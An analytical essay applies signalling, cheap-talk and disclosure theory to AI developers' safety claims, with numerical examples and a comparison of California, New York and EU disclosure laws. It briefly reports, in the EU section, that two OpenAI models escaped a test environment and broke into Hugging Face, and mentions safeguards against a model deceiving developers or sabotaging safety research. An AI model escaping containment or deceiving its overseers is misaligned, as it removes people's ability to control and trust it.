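*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how education can signal productivity. In the paper's example, employers can't tell workers who produce 2 from workers who produce 1. An amount y of schooling costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't get the required schooling if y* is above 1, and the more productive ones will if it is below 2. Any requirement between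 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups and confirms employers' belief that workers who meet it are more productive, even though schooling doesn't raise anyone's productivity in this example.

Schooling works as a signal here only because it costs the two groups different amounts. Delaying a model's release likewise signals safety only if the delay costs safe and careless developers different amounts. Suppose that being thought safe is worth 30 to a developer, and that each month of delay costs a safe developer 2 and a careless one 8. The safe developer will wait up to 15 months, and the careless one up to 3.75. If customers require a delay between these limits, only the safe developer will meet it. If a month of delay costs both developers 5, both will wait up to 6 months, so customers can't use a required delay to tell them apart.

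Spence adds that signals must be available in suitable amounts. If the only possible delays were 3 months and 16 months, both developers would choose 3 months.

Separation can leave everyone worse off, including the people who signal successfully. When half the workers in Spence's example are of each kind, employers who can't tell them apart pay everyone 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive get less than 1.5 after paying for school. Requiring more schooling adds to the cost without sorting workers any better. Similarly, customers who came to expect a 14-month delay would learn no more about the two developers than customers who expected a 4-month delay.

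Spence's model also has pooling equilibria, in which everyone sends the signal and it conveys nothing. Suppose half of all developers are safe, and customers treat any developer without a published safety policy as careless. Customers then assume that a developer with a policy is average, which is worth 15 to the developer. If the policy costs 2 for a safe developer and 8 for a careless one, both publish one. Neither stops, because customers would then treat it as careless, and customers never see a developer without a policy that might change their minds. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, gives the example of an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it, which any company could make.

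### How a signal wears out

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to AI developers. The paper is conceptual and has no data. It defines beneficence signalling as any way developers can express that their technology and methods are good for society. This includes press releases and ethics principles, but also what a company visibly does or doesn't do, so a developer does not fully control the signals it sends.

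On this account, employees may sincerely draft a set of ethical principles, yet the company's incentives can make the document useless for predicting what the company will do. Rosenstock therefore recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake, like the high jumps that show predators a gazelle is difficult to catch. Harmless frogs, by contrast, can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. If a signal can be faked, attaching a cost to it can also make it reliable, as long as the cost does not overburden honest senders.

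Rosenstock is less confident than Spence that a good signal will stay good. Once customers or regulators reward a measure, companies start to pursue the measure instead of what it stood for, which is known as Goodhart's law. In the delayed-release example, careless developers might find ways to make waiting cheaper, perhaps by finishing a model early and starting the waiting period while they worked on the next. If their cost fell from 8 a month to 3, customers would have to require a delay of more than 10 months instead of 3.75, and the safe developer's total cost would rise from about 7.5 to more than 20. If it fell to 2, the same as the safe developer's monthly cost, no required delay would distinguish the two.

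Rosenstock suggests relying on several kinds of evidence, because gaming all of them is harder than gaming a single score. This helps only if customers can follow them all. AI developers know far more than their customers. Rosenstock points out that they can mislead without saying anything untrue, for instance by advertising a good result on one measure and omitting a poor result on a related one. They can also publish through academic channels, where readers expect writers to have no commercial motive.

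### Telling regulators one thing and customers another

When a statement has no direct consequences for the speaker, adding a second audience can make it more or less believable. For example, a developer might tell regulators that AI is dangerous, because it wants common rules that would hold back its competitors, while telling customers that its product is safe. If it would say these things whether or not they were true, neither audience should believe what it hears in private.

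*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows how this can change when both audiences hear the same statement. In its model, the speaker knows which of two things is true. Let v be what the speaker gains if the first audience believes the truth instead of the opposite, and let w be what the speaker gains if the second audience does. Either can be negative. An audience can believe a private statement only if the speaker's gain from that audience is at least zero whichever is true. A public statement can be believed if v + w is at least zero whichever is true. The following numbers illustrate this for the developer.

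| What is true | v, from customers believing it | w, from regulators believing it | v + w |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product is safe | 20 | −10 | 10 |
| The product is dangerous | −10 | 20 | 10 |

The developer would deceive customers about a dangerous product and regulators about a safe one if it spoke to each group privately, but it does best to tell the truth in both cases when it speaks publicly. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their own example is a firm that wants a high rating from bond analysts and low wage demands from its union, so it has reason to overstate its profits to the analysts and understate them to the union.

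Opposite temptations make the developer's announcement informative only if their strength depends on whether the product is dangerous. The table assumes that fooling customers about a dangerous product is worth only 10, since accidents would soon drive them away, and that the developer wants rules more when its product is dangerous. If customers' good opinion were worth 20 and rules were worth 10 whether or not the product was dangerous, the developer would always announce that the product was safe, and nobody could learn anything from the announcement.

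Adding a second audience can also stop a developer from being honest with the first, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Suppose the developer gains 5 when regulators know the truth, but a reputation for safety with customers is worth 20 whether or not it is deserved. Regulators can believe a private report of danger. In public, admitting the danger would gain 5 and lose 20, so the developer would deny it. Regulators would then learn more from confidential reports than from a public hearing. If the developer gained 30 instead of 5 when regulators knew the truth, it would tell the truth in public, and customers could believe it too.

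Investors can have either effect too. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that can talk credibly to the capital market but would always try to discourage a potential competitor. Its public statements, which both audiences hear, are credible if it cares more about raising finance than about deterring the competitor, and worthless if it cares more about deterrence.

A developer may prefer to stay vague even when people would believe its public statements. Suppose customers buy unless they are convinced the product is dangerous, and regulators write rules unless they are convinced it is safe. With the payoffs in the table, a developer that says nothing definite keeps its customers and gets the rules it wants. This is worth 10 more than telling the truth, whether the product is dangerous or safe.

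Real developers can also avoid contradicting themselves by making the two claims about different things. A developer can warn regulators that future AI systems could be dangerous and tell customers that its current product is safe, and the claims are consistent even if customers hear both. Saying "This technology is dangerous, and we are the careful ones" helps the developer with both audiences whether or not it is true, so saying it publicly makes it no more believable.

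Farrell and Gibbons proved that a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private would also be honest in public. McLean's *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008) found exceptions when the speaker can be of three types instead of two. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory test by Battaglini and Makarov, found clear evidence that adding an audience changes communication between a sender and a receiver. As theory predicts, more information got through in games with a separating equilibrium than in games with only a babbling one.

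### Safety that business customers can use

Business customers may reward safety without having to trust any claim. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. Accidents cost the firms money, and safety training makes accidents rarer. The provider invests in training first and bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then add their own training and compete for customers. The firms know how much the provider has invested, so it doesn't need to persuade them.

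In this model, competition makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents gains an advantage over the others. With five firms whose products are moderately similar (γ = 0.5 in the paper's notation, with β = 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that the firms aim for about 53 percent more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. But fiercer competition can also reduce the total amount of safety data, because firms with lower profits have less to gain from avoiding accidents.

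The provider earns higher fees from a safer model even if no one blames it for accidents, but it tends to invest too little because it has to share the benefit with the firms. It supplies about a quarter of the amount that would maximise the industry's profit when bargaining power is equal, firms pay by subscription, and the provider's data is only moderately useful for the firms' own tasks (ρ = 0.5).

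Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, which limits how far the result applies to the race between AI developers. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it, but it has much less reason to pay extra to reduce the risk of a disaster that would hit its competitors and everyone else just as hard.

### How large the reward would have to be

The two-speed race gives a rough standard for judging the evidence. At a hazard of p = 0.2, Fast was dominant, and a lone Fast developer took 80 points of market share. Suppose customers can tell who is Careful and move x points from a Fast developer to a Careful rival. The payoff from going Fast against a Careful rival is then 0.8(80 − x). When x is above 17.5, this is less than 50, the payoff when both are Careful, and the race becomes a stag hunt. The payoff from being Careful against a Fast rival is 0.8(20 + x), which exceeds the 40 each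 gets when both are Fast once x is above 30. Careful is then dominant. Customers could therefore end the race without an agreement between developers, but they would have to move nearly a third of the market and correctly identify who was careful.

People say they value safety. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a survey in which 1,396 people said what they wanted from AI and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. They gave safety an average importance of 80.5 out of 100, behind helpfulness, factual accuracy and fluency. When they explained why they had chosen a particular answer, safety's average fell to 72.1. Features the survey never asked about, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely related to the ratings as text-based measures of the qualities people said they wanted.

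Reputation was somewhat linked to choice, since people who gave a quality high priority tended to favour models that other participants saw as strong on it. But participants rated single answers rather than companies, and they did so in late 2023.

People also say they would pay to protect their own data. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment in which people bid for a label that, unlike most real labels, perfectly guaranteed that their data would not leak. On average, they bid close to the theoretically optimal amount, and those who used the personalised AI service bid more than that.

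*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. In hypothetical choices between plans, they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations and $2.97 to keep the conversations out of training. More than 80 percent were concerned about how companies used their data, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou, who works at the company Profound, did not ask what people would pay for a safer model. Privacy benefits the person who pays for it, so these figures probably overstate what customers would pay to reduce a risk that everyone shares.

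### Customers after the Pentagon dispute

In the most visible recent case of customers responding to a company's stand, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and lost its Pentagon contract on February 27, 2026. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), the Pentagon had agreed to similar limits with OpenAI. On February 28, Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States.

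International Business Times UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires* cites estimates from Sensor Tower, a market research firm, that removals of the ChatGPT app jumped 295 percent that Saturday, while downloads fell 13 percent and then another 5 percent on Sunday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose 775 percent. Anthropic said more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude, but it was also losing large partnerships with defence contractors, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

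Spence's theory would explain why customers treated the two companies so differently when both said they had set limits. Anthropic had given up a contract to keep its limits, which a company that didn't care about them would have had little reason to do. But customers had other reasons too. Axios found people citing a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting President Trump.

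Claude's popularity was also rising before the dispute. KQ2, an American television station, put it at about number 42 among free iPhone apps in early February, when Anthropic ran an advertisement attacking OpenAI during the Super Bowl. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's free active users had grown by over 60 percent since the start of the year, which includes the weeks before the dispute. The technology site 9to5Mac later described Claude's time at the top as brief.

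Zou's survey, about three months later, shows that greater trust does not always bring greater market share. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59 percent put Claude higher, and 66 percent of those who ranked both Claude and Google's Gemini did the same. But only 7 percent of users had Claude as their main assistant, against 58 percent for ChatGPT and 25 percent for Gemini. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76 percent of its users, but for only 41 percent of people who had heard of it and did not use it. Using Claude may lead people to trust it, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it. If use comes first, safety claims alone will win few new customers.

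Even if all of that 7 percent had chosen Claude for its reputation for safety, they would make up less than half of the 17.5 points needed to change the race in the example. The comparison is rough, because the example has only two developers and the survey counts people instead of revenue. Businesses also buy AI, and Axios attributed much of Claude's growth among them to new products.

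## Silence, disclosure and penalties for false claims

A safe developer wants customers to know that it is safe, but a careless rival can say the same without evidence. If outsiders can check the evidence, the safe developer can prove its claim, and customers have reason to wonder why its rival offers no proof. If outsiders can check only later, a penalty for false claims may still discourage the careless developer from making them.

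### Why silence looks bad

Suppose five developers have tested their models for safety and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. Each can publish its score or withhold it, but can't fake it. Customers value each developer according to how safe they think it is. If all five stay silent, customers can't tell them apart and value each at the average, 50.

The safest developer can raise its value from 50 to 90 by publishing. Once it does, customers know that the four silent developers average 40, so the one with 70 publishes too. The average of those still silent falls to 30, so the developer with 50 has a reason to publish, and then to 20, so the developer with 30 does too. The last developer gains nothing by publishing its 10, because customers already infer that value from its silence.

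Economists call this process unravelling. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) credit the result to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published it in 1981. In the sales example in *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product. The argument works for any number of developers. Customers value each member of a silent group at the group's average, so the best member gains by disclosing, and this repeats until only the worst are left.

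Proof of a developer's plans could also solve Aumann's problem with promises. If developers could let rivals inspect their training schedules, a developer that planned to be Careful would do so, and its rival could assume that a developer that refused planned to be Fast. This would help in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where Fast is dominant.

### Why developers can stay silent anyway

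The Duke slides list two conditions for complete unravelling. The first is that the company always has the information and the market knows that it does. The second is that disclosure costs nothing. AI developers often meet neither condition.

Publishing a safety test can give away a trade secret, show rivals how far a model has progressed or supply evidence for a lawsuit. Suppose that safety is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that disclosure costs c. If every developer above some cutoff t publishes, the silent ones average t/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way:

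t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

When the cost of publishing, c, is 0.1, 80 percent of developers publish. At c = 0.3, only 40 percent do, and at 0.5 or above nobody does. When c is 0.3, a developer with a safety of 0.5 gets 0.2 by publishing and 0.3 by staying silent. Customers are right to think less of silent developers on average, but they can't tell this developer from one with a safety of 0.05.

Developers may also have nothing to disclose. In 1985, the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that unravelling stops short when outsiders can't tell whether a company has information. Suppose that disclosure is free, but only half of all developers have test results. The silent ones then include the untested half, whose average safety is 0.5, and tested developers with results below t, whose average is t/2. A developer at the cutoff is indifferent if customers value silence at exactly t:

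(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5t × t/2)/(0.5 + 0.5t) = t, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

Developers with results below 0.41 therefore stay silent, and customers cannot tell them from developers that have no results. The cutoff falls slowly as testing spreads, to 0.24 when 90 percent of developers have results and 0.09 when 99 percent do. Customers undervalue developers that really have no results, rating them at 0.41 although their average safety is 0.5.

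### The incentive not to test

Whether a developer in this position wants to run tests depends on what it can do with the results. If it can test in secret and publish only results above 0.41, its expected value is 0.59, compared with 0.41 if it doesn't test, so it should test if the cost is less than about 0.17. Testing is attractive in large part because the developer can withhold a bad result.

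Now suppose the law requires developers to publish every result they have but doesn't require them to test. Silence then means that a developer has not tested, so customers value it at 0.5. Testing also yields 0.5 on average, because good and bad results balance out, so any cost of testing is enough to make a developer prefer not to test. A bad result could also force it to delay a release, or show a court that its managers knew of a danger.

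Developers usually have some idea of how a test will turn out, which weakens the incentive not to test. Those that expect good results will still test, which gives customers reason to suspect the others. But a developer that expects bad results gains by not confirming them, so a duty to publish results is more informative if it comes with a duty to test.

### People who give silence the benefit of the doubt

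Unravelling also depends on an audience that assumes the worst when a sender is silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

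The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were right on average, so staying silent was a good response to receivers who were too trusting.

The effect can be large even if disclosure is free and every developer has results. Suppose half of customers value a silent developer at 0.5, as if silence meant nothing, while the other half correctly value it at t/2. The average valuation equals t when t is one third, so a third of developers stay silent. If only a fifth of customers make this mistake, a sixth of developers stay silent.

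Feedback helped the receivers, but customers of AI companies get little feedback about the most serious risks. Someone who buys a disappointing product soon finds out what the seller left out, but a company can withhold evidence of a rare catastrophic risk for years without anything happening to make customers more suspicious. The main recommendation in a VoxEU column about the experiment is that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

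### When a false claim pays

Customers often have to act before anyone can check a claim. Let G be what a developer gains if they believe a false one, d the probability that it is caught and punished, and F the penalty. The penalty deters the lie if

G ≤ dF.

The probability d covers every step between the lie and the payment. If there is a 50 percent chance that someone notices the lie, a 50 percent chance that a regulator then sues and a 50 percent chance that it wins, d is 12.5 percent, and the penalty has to be at least eight times the gain.

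Suppose a company has annual revenue of $500 million, the level above which the strictest duties in California's and New York's AI safety laws apply. If a false safety claim raises its revenue by 1 percent for a year, and half of that increase is profit, the company gains $2.5 million. If the chance of punishment is 20 percent, the penalty must be at least $12.5 million to offset that gain. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the same assumptions give a gain of $100 million and a minimum penalty of $500 million.

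A penalty can also be too high if regulators make mistakes. Suppose the smaller company's claim is true, but it has a 2 percent chance of being punished anyway. If the penalty is below $125 million, the company will still make the claim, because the expected penalty is less than the $2.5 million it stands to gain. Above that, it is better off saying nothing. Better detection of false claims allows a lower penalty, so honest companies lose less if they are punished by mistake.

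Fines are less useful against lies that lead to disaster, because nobody can collect a fine from a company that the disaster has destroyed. In the running example at p = 0.5, a Fast developer gains 15 by convincing its rival that it will be Careful. It survives to face the penalty only half the time, so dF, the chance of punishment multiplied by the fine, has to be at least 30 to deter the lie. A lone Fast developer that survives has 80, so even a fine that took all of it would deter the lie only if the chance of punishment were at least 37.5 percent.

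### How punishing half-truths can produce silence

Many misleading claims are true but incomplete. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) study companies that publicise their environmental successes but not their failures. In their model, an activist may audit a company and penalise it for disclosing the good news without the bad. More pressure from activists deters this selective disclosure, but it also leads some companies to disclose less about their environmental performance.

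A penalty for publishing only favorable results could lead a developer with one good test result and one bad one to publish neither. Suppose, for illustration, that customers value the developer at 60 if it publishes only the good result, 40 if it publishes nothing and 30 if it publishes both. Without a penalty, it publishes only the good result. An expected penalty of 35 reduces the payoff from doing so to 25, so the developer publishes nothing, and customers no longer see the good result.

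If customers had been more suspicious and valued a silent developer at only 25, the same penalty would have led the developer to publish both results. The threat of a penalty therefore produces fuller disclosure only when silence is worse for the developer than telling the whole truth.

Lyon and Maxwell also find that companies expected to perform better don't consistently disclose more, so how much a company discloses is a poor guide to its performance. Environmental management systems discourage companies with poor expected performance from greenwashing, which may justify policies that encourage companies to adopt these systems. A duty to test AI models could work similarly, because a developer known to have tested for every major risk can't plausibly claim ignorance about those it doesn't disclose.

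### What developers must publish by law

California, New York and the European Union have turned some voluntary safety disclosures into legal duties. The table compares their rules as of early December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
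| What developers must publish | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Summary of the content used for training |
| What they must give officials | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Technical documentation |
| Who can check | State emergency office reviews incident reports; Attorney General can sue | New state office, helped by a university centre; Attorney General can sue | AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models |
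| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement so far | No publicly known case | None, since the law is not yet in force | Requests for information; no publicly known fine |

The two state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so they don't cover a dangerous model trained with less. The duties to publish a framework and risk summaries apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

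#### California

SB 53, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and to follow it. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

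A developer has considerable freedom over what evidence it must show. The summaries cover the assessments its own framework calls for, so a developer that promises fewer tests has fewer results to report. It can also redact trade secrets and some other sensitive information, though it must describe and justify the omissions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Outsiders have few ways to check the rest. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) notes that SB 53 lacks the third-party audits included in an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed. Employees who assess serious risks can report violations, and the law protects them from retaliation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties.

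The maximum penalty of $1 million is too low to deter the lie in the example, even if punishment is certain, because the smaller company gains $2.5 million. A court could find several violations, but the larger company would be deterred only if it expected at least 100 of them. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. A $10 million penalty would have deterred the smaller company if the chance of punishment was at least 25 percent, but it would not have deterred the larger one.

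The first public dispute under the law shows why that chance may be low. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company was treating the model as High capability in cybersecurity, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

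*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework calls for protection against a High-risk model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that this protection was necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

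A regulator that suspects a violation may first have to determine what the company promised. Since developers write their own frameworks, they can lower the chance of punishment by being vague. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith lowers it further. That exception also protects honest developers who make mistakes, so removing it could lead them to say less.

#### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is close to California's law but requires developers to describe their safety practices "in detail". They must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

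New York is also assigning more people to check AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new state office that will oversee large developers, and a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' frameworks. The Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

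These checks may raise the chance of punishment, but the penalties remain small. A $3 million fine for a repeat violation would deter the smaller company in the example only if the chance of punishment were at least 83 percent. A developer that doesn't file the required disclosure statement with the state can also be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring independent audits of whether developers comply with their safety duties, according to The Paypers. An audit can reveal omissions as well as false claims.

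#### The European Union

The EU relies more on disclosure to officials than to the public. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that providers of general-purpose AI models must give certain information to authorities or to companies that build on their models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm.

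Officials can check the information they receive. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate models and restrict market access. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a channel for employees and contractors to report violations anonymously.

The maximum fine grows with turnover, so it is large enough to matter to both companies in the example. It is $15 million for the smaller company and $600 million for the larger, treating euros and dollars as equal. Each fine is six times what the company gains from the lie, so about a 17 percent chance of being fined is enough to deter it. But these fines are for breaking the EU's AI rules or misleading the officials who enforce them, and don't necessarily cover an exaggerated safety claim in an advertisement.

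Regulators may rarely impose the maximum fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that corrective orders would probably outnumber major fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. If the larger company in the example earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a month's exclusion would cost it about $333 million in sales.

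The EU's AI Office used its powers within weeks of getting them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates its first formal requests for information to August 29, 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24. Mondaq says some requests covered safety, security and independent evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

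Those companies' silence was easy to notice because the law specified what they had to publish, but undisclosed dangers are harder to find. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Yicai journalist 高 (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

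### How much developers disclose

Two regular scorecards track what developers disclose. One is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies received grades in the D range. The grades reflect the experts' judgement of each company's safety practices as well as how much it discloses.

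The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure more directly. Companies get one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about their models, such as how they trained them and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the later edition changed some indicators and added companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. A high score means a company publishes a lot, whether or not its models are safe.

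Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people used their models and with what effects. The theory suggests some reasons. Disclosing details of training data can help copyright holders sue, and disclosing computing power can help rivals. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has measured its model's effects, so the company can withhold bad findings without revealing that it has any.

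If unravelling were complete, every company except those with the worst results would publish its results. Instead, the five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the bad publicity of a low score but have little incentive to lead on transparency.

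## Conditional pledges and costly signals

Audits and fines can back up a developer's claims about its safety record, but promises about its future speed are harder to support. At p = 0.2 in the running example, Fast is dominant, so a rival's promise to be Careful doesn't change a developer's choice, even if the developer believes it. The promise can change that choice if it is conditional on what the developer does.

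### Careful if you are

Suppose one developer pledges to be Careful if its rival is Careful and Fast if its rival is Fast, and a court would enforce the pledge. Both developers then get 50 if the rival is Careful and 40 if it is Fast. The rival can no longer get 64 by going Fast against a Careful developer, so it does best to be Careful.

If both developers make this matching pledge and someone enforces it, both being Careful is an equilibrium. At p = 0.2, a breach leads to both going Fast, which yields 40 instead of 50. The equilibrium holds at any hazard above zero, because both going Fast yields only 50(1 − p). An unconditional pledge works much less well. A developer that promises to be Careful whatever happens gets 16 when its rival goes Fast, which the rival will do at p = 0.2.

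Two developers who make matching pledges can both go Fast without breaking their word, since neither has a Careful rival. To close this loophole, the pledges can specify that both start out Careful, or they can depend on whether the rival has signed the same pledge.

Courts can rarely force a company to build more slowly, but they may be able to fine it for breaking a promise. If both developers have simply promised to be Careful, one that breaks its promise gains 64 − 50 = 14. As with false claims, the fine must be at least the gain divided by d, the chance of detection, or 28 if d is 50 percent and 70 if d is 20 percent. There is also a one-in-five chance that a disaster destroys the company before it can pay, which raises the minimum to 17.5/d. If d is below about 22 percent, that is more than the 80 the company would have.

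With matching pledges, the rival's response does some of the work of a fine. Suppose d is the chance that the rival notices a breach early enough to go Fast too. The breach then yields

40d + 64(1 − d) = 64 − 24d,

which is less than 50 if d is above about 58 percent. The pledges then need no fine at all. At d = 50 percent, a fine of 4 is enough if the company always survives to pay it, compared with 28 for the simple promise. The advantage disappears if rivals notice too late to catch up.

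### Pledges with sanctions in a longer race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds pledges to the race in which developers play SAFE or UNSAFE over many rounds, and compares five strategies. Before a race, each of two players can commit to playing SAFE in every round. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and only players that break it face punishment.

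| Strategy | Commits? | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| AS-out | No | Always plays SAFE |
| AU-out | No | Always plays UNSAFE |
| AS-in | Yes | Plays SAFE if the other player also commits, otherwise UNSAFE |
| PS | Yes | Same as AS-in, but also punishes a partner that breaks the commitment |
| AU-in | Yes | Always plays UNSAFE, despite the commitment |

AS-in and PS both make the matching pledge, but an AS-in player leaves the work of punishing cheats to others.

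With the standard values (a prize of 10,000, 100 rounds and UNSAFE players moving 1.5 times as fast), two SAFE players get 51 each per round. If the risk of a setback is 0.6, two UNSAFE players get only 30.8 each. An AU-out player therefore gets 30.8 against a PS player, which responds to the refusal by racing too, while two PS players get 51 each. If the risk is 0.2, two UNSAFE players get 61.6 each, so AU-out is the better strategy, and nobody punishes it.

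Without sanctions, the pledges would not hold at a risk of 0.6. An AU-in player would get about 61 by cheating a partner that kept its pledge, while the partner would get 0.6. At risks above about 0.67, SAFE is already the best response to SAFE, so a player that trusts its partner has no reason to cheat.

Punishment in the model slows the cheat down, from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5 in the main simulations. A partner that punishes also slows down, and the outcome depends on how much. If the partner's speed falls from 1 to 0.7, it can still overtake the cheat, but if it falls to 0, the cheat wins. Han and colleagues find that some cheats survive when punishing slows the partner this much. They found similar results when an institution outside the race, such as the European Union or the United Nations, did the punishing.

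The next table compares voluntary commitments with a blanket rule that punishes all UNSAFE play.

| Setback risk | Better for the two players | Under the blanket rule | With voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Both UNSAFE | Too much SAFE play if punishment is cheap and effective | UNSAFE prevails |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Both SAFE | UNSAFE often prevails if punishing is expensive | UNSAFE is less common |
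| Above 0.78 | Both SAFE | SAFE prevails | SAFE prevails |

In the middle range, commitments help most at the lower risks. At a risk of 0.6, they reduced UNSAFE play for most strengths of punishment, while at 0.75 SAFE was dominant with or without them.

A regulator that knew the risk could match the results of voluntary commitments by punishing UNSAFE play only where it was harmful. Han and colleagues argue that nobody can know the risk of a new technology early enough, and that voluntary commitments avoid this problem because developers can decline to make them when the risk is low.

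That argument is weaker when a disaster would also harm others. In this model, a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk, so letting a developer refuse the pledge does little harm when the risk is low. If a disaster would also destroy its rivals or kill people outside the race, a developer could refuse because the risk to itself was acceptable, even though the total harm was not. The model also has only two developers, and with five, a single refusal could release the other four from their pledges.

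### Four ways to pay for credibility

A developer can make a promise more believable by accepting a cost, even if nobody will enforce the promise. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes four kinds of costly signal from the study of international relations and applies them to AI. The kinds differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later.

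| Signal | When the sender pays | A developer's example | The insincere sender it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise to test every model before release | One that would lose more from a broken promise than it would gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A pause in training | One that gains less from being believed than a sincere sender does |
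| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Permanent access for outside evaluators | One that can't afford the payments for long |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | A deposit that it forfeits by speeding up | One that would gain less by speeding up than it would forfeit |

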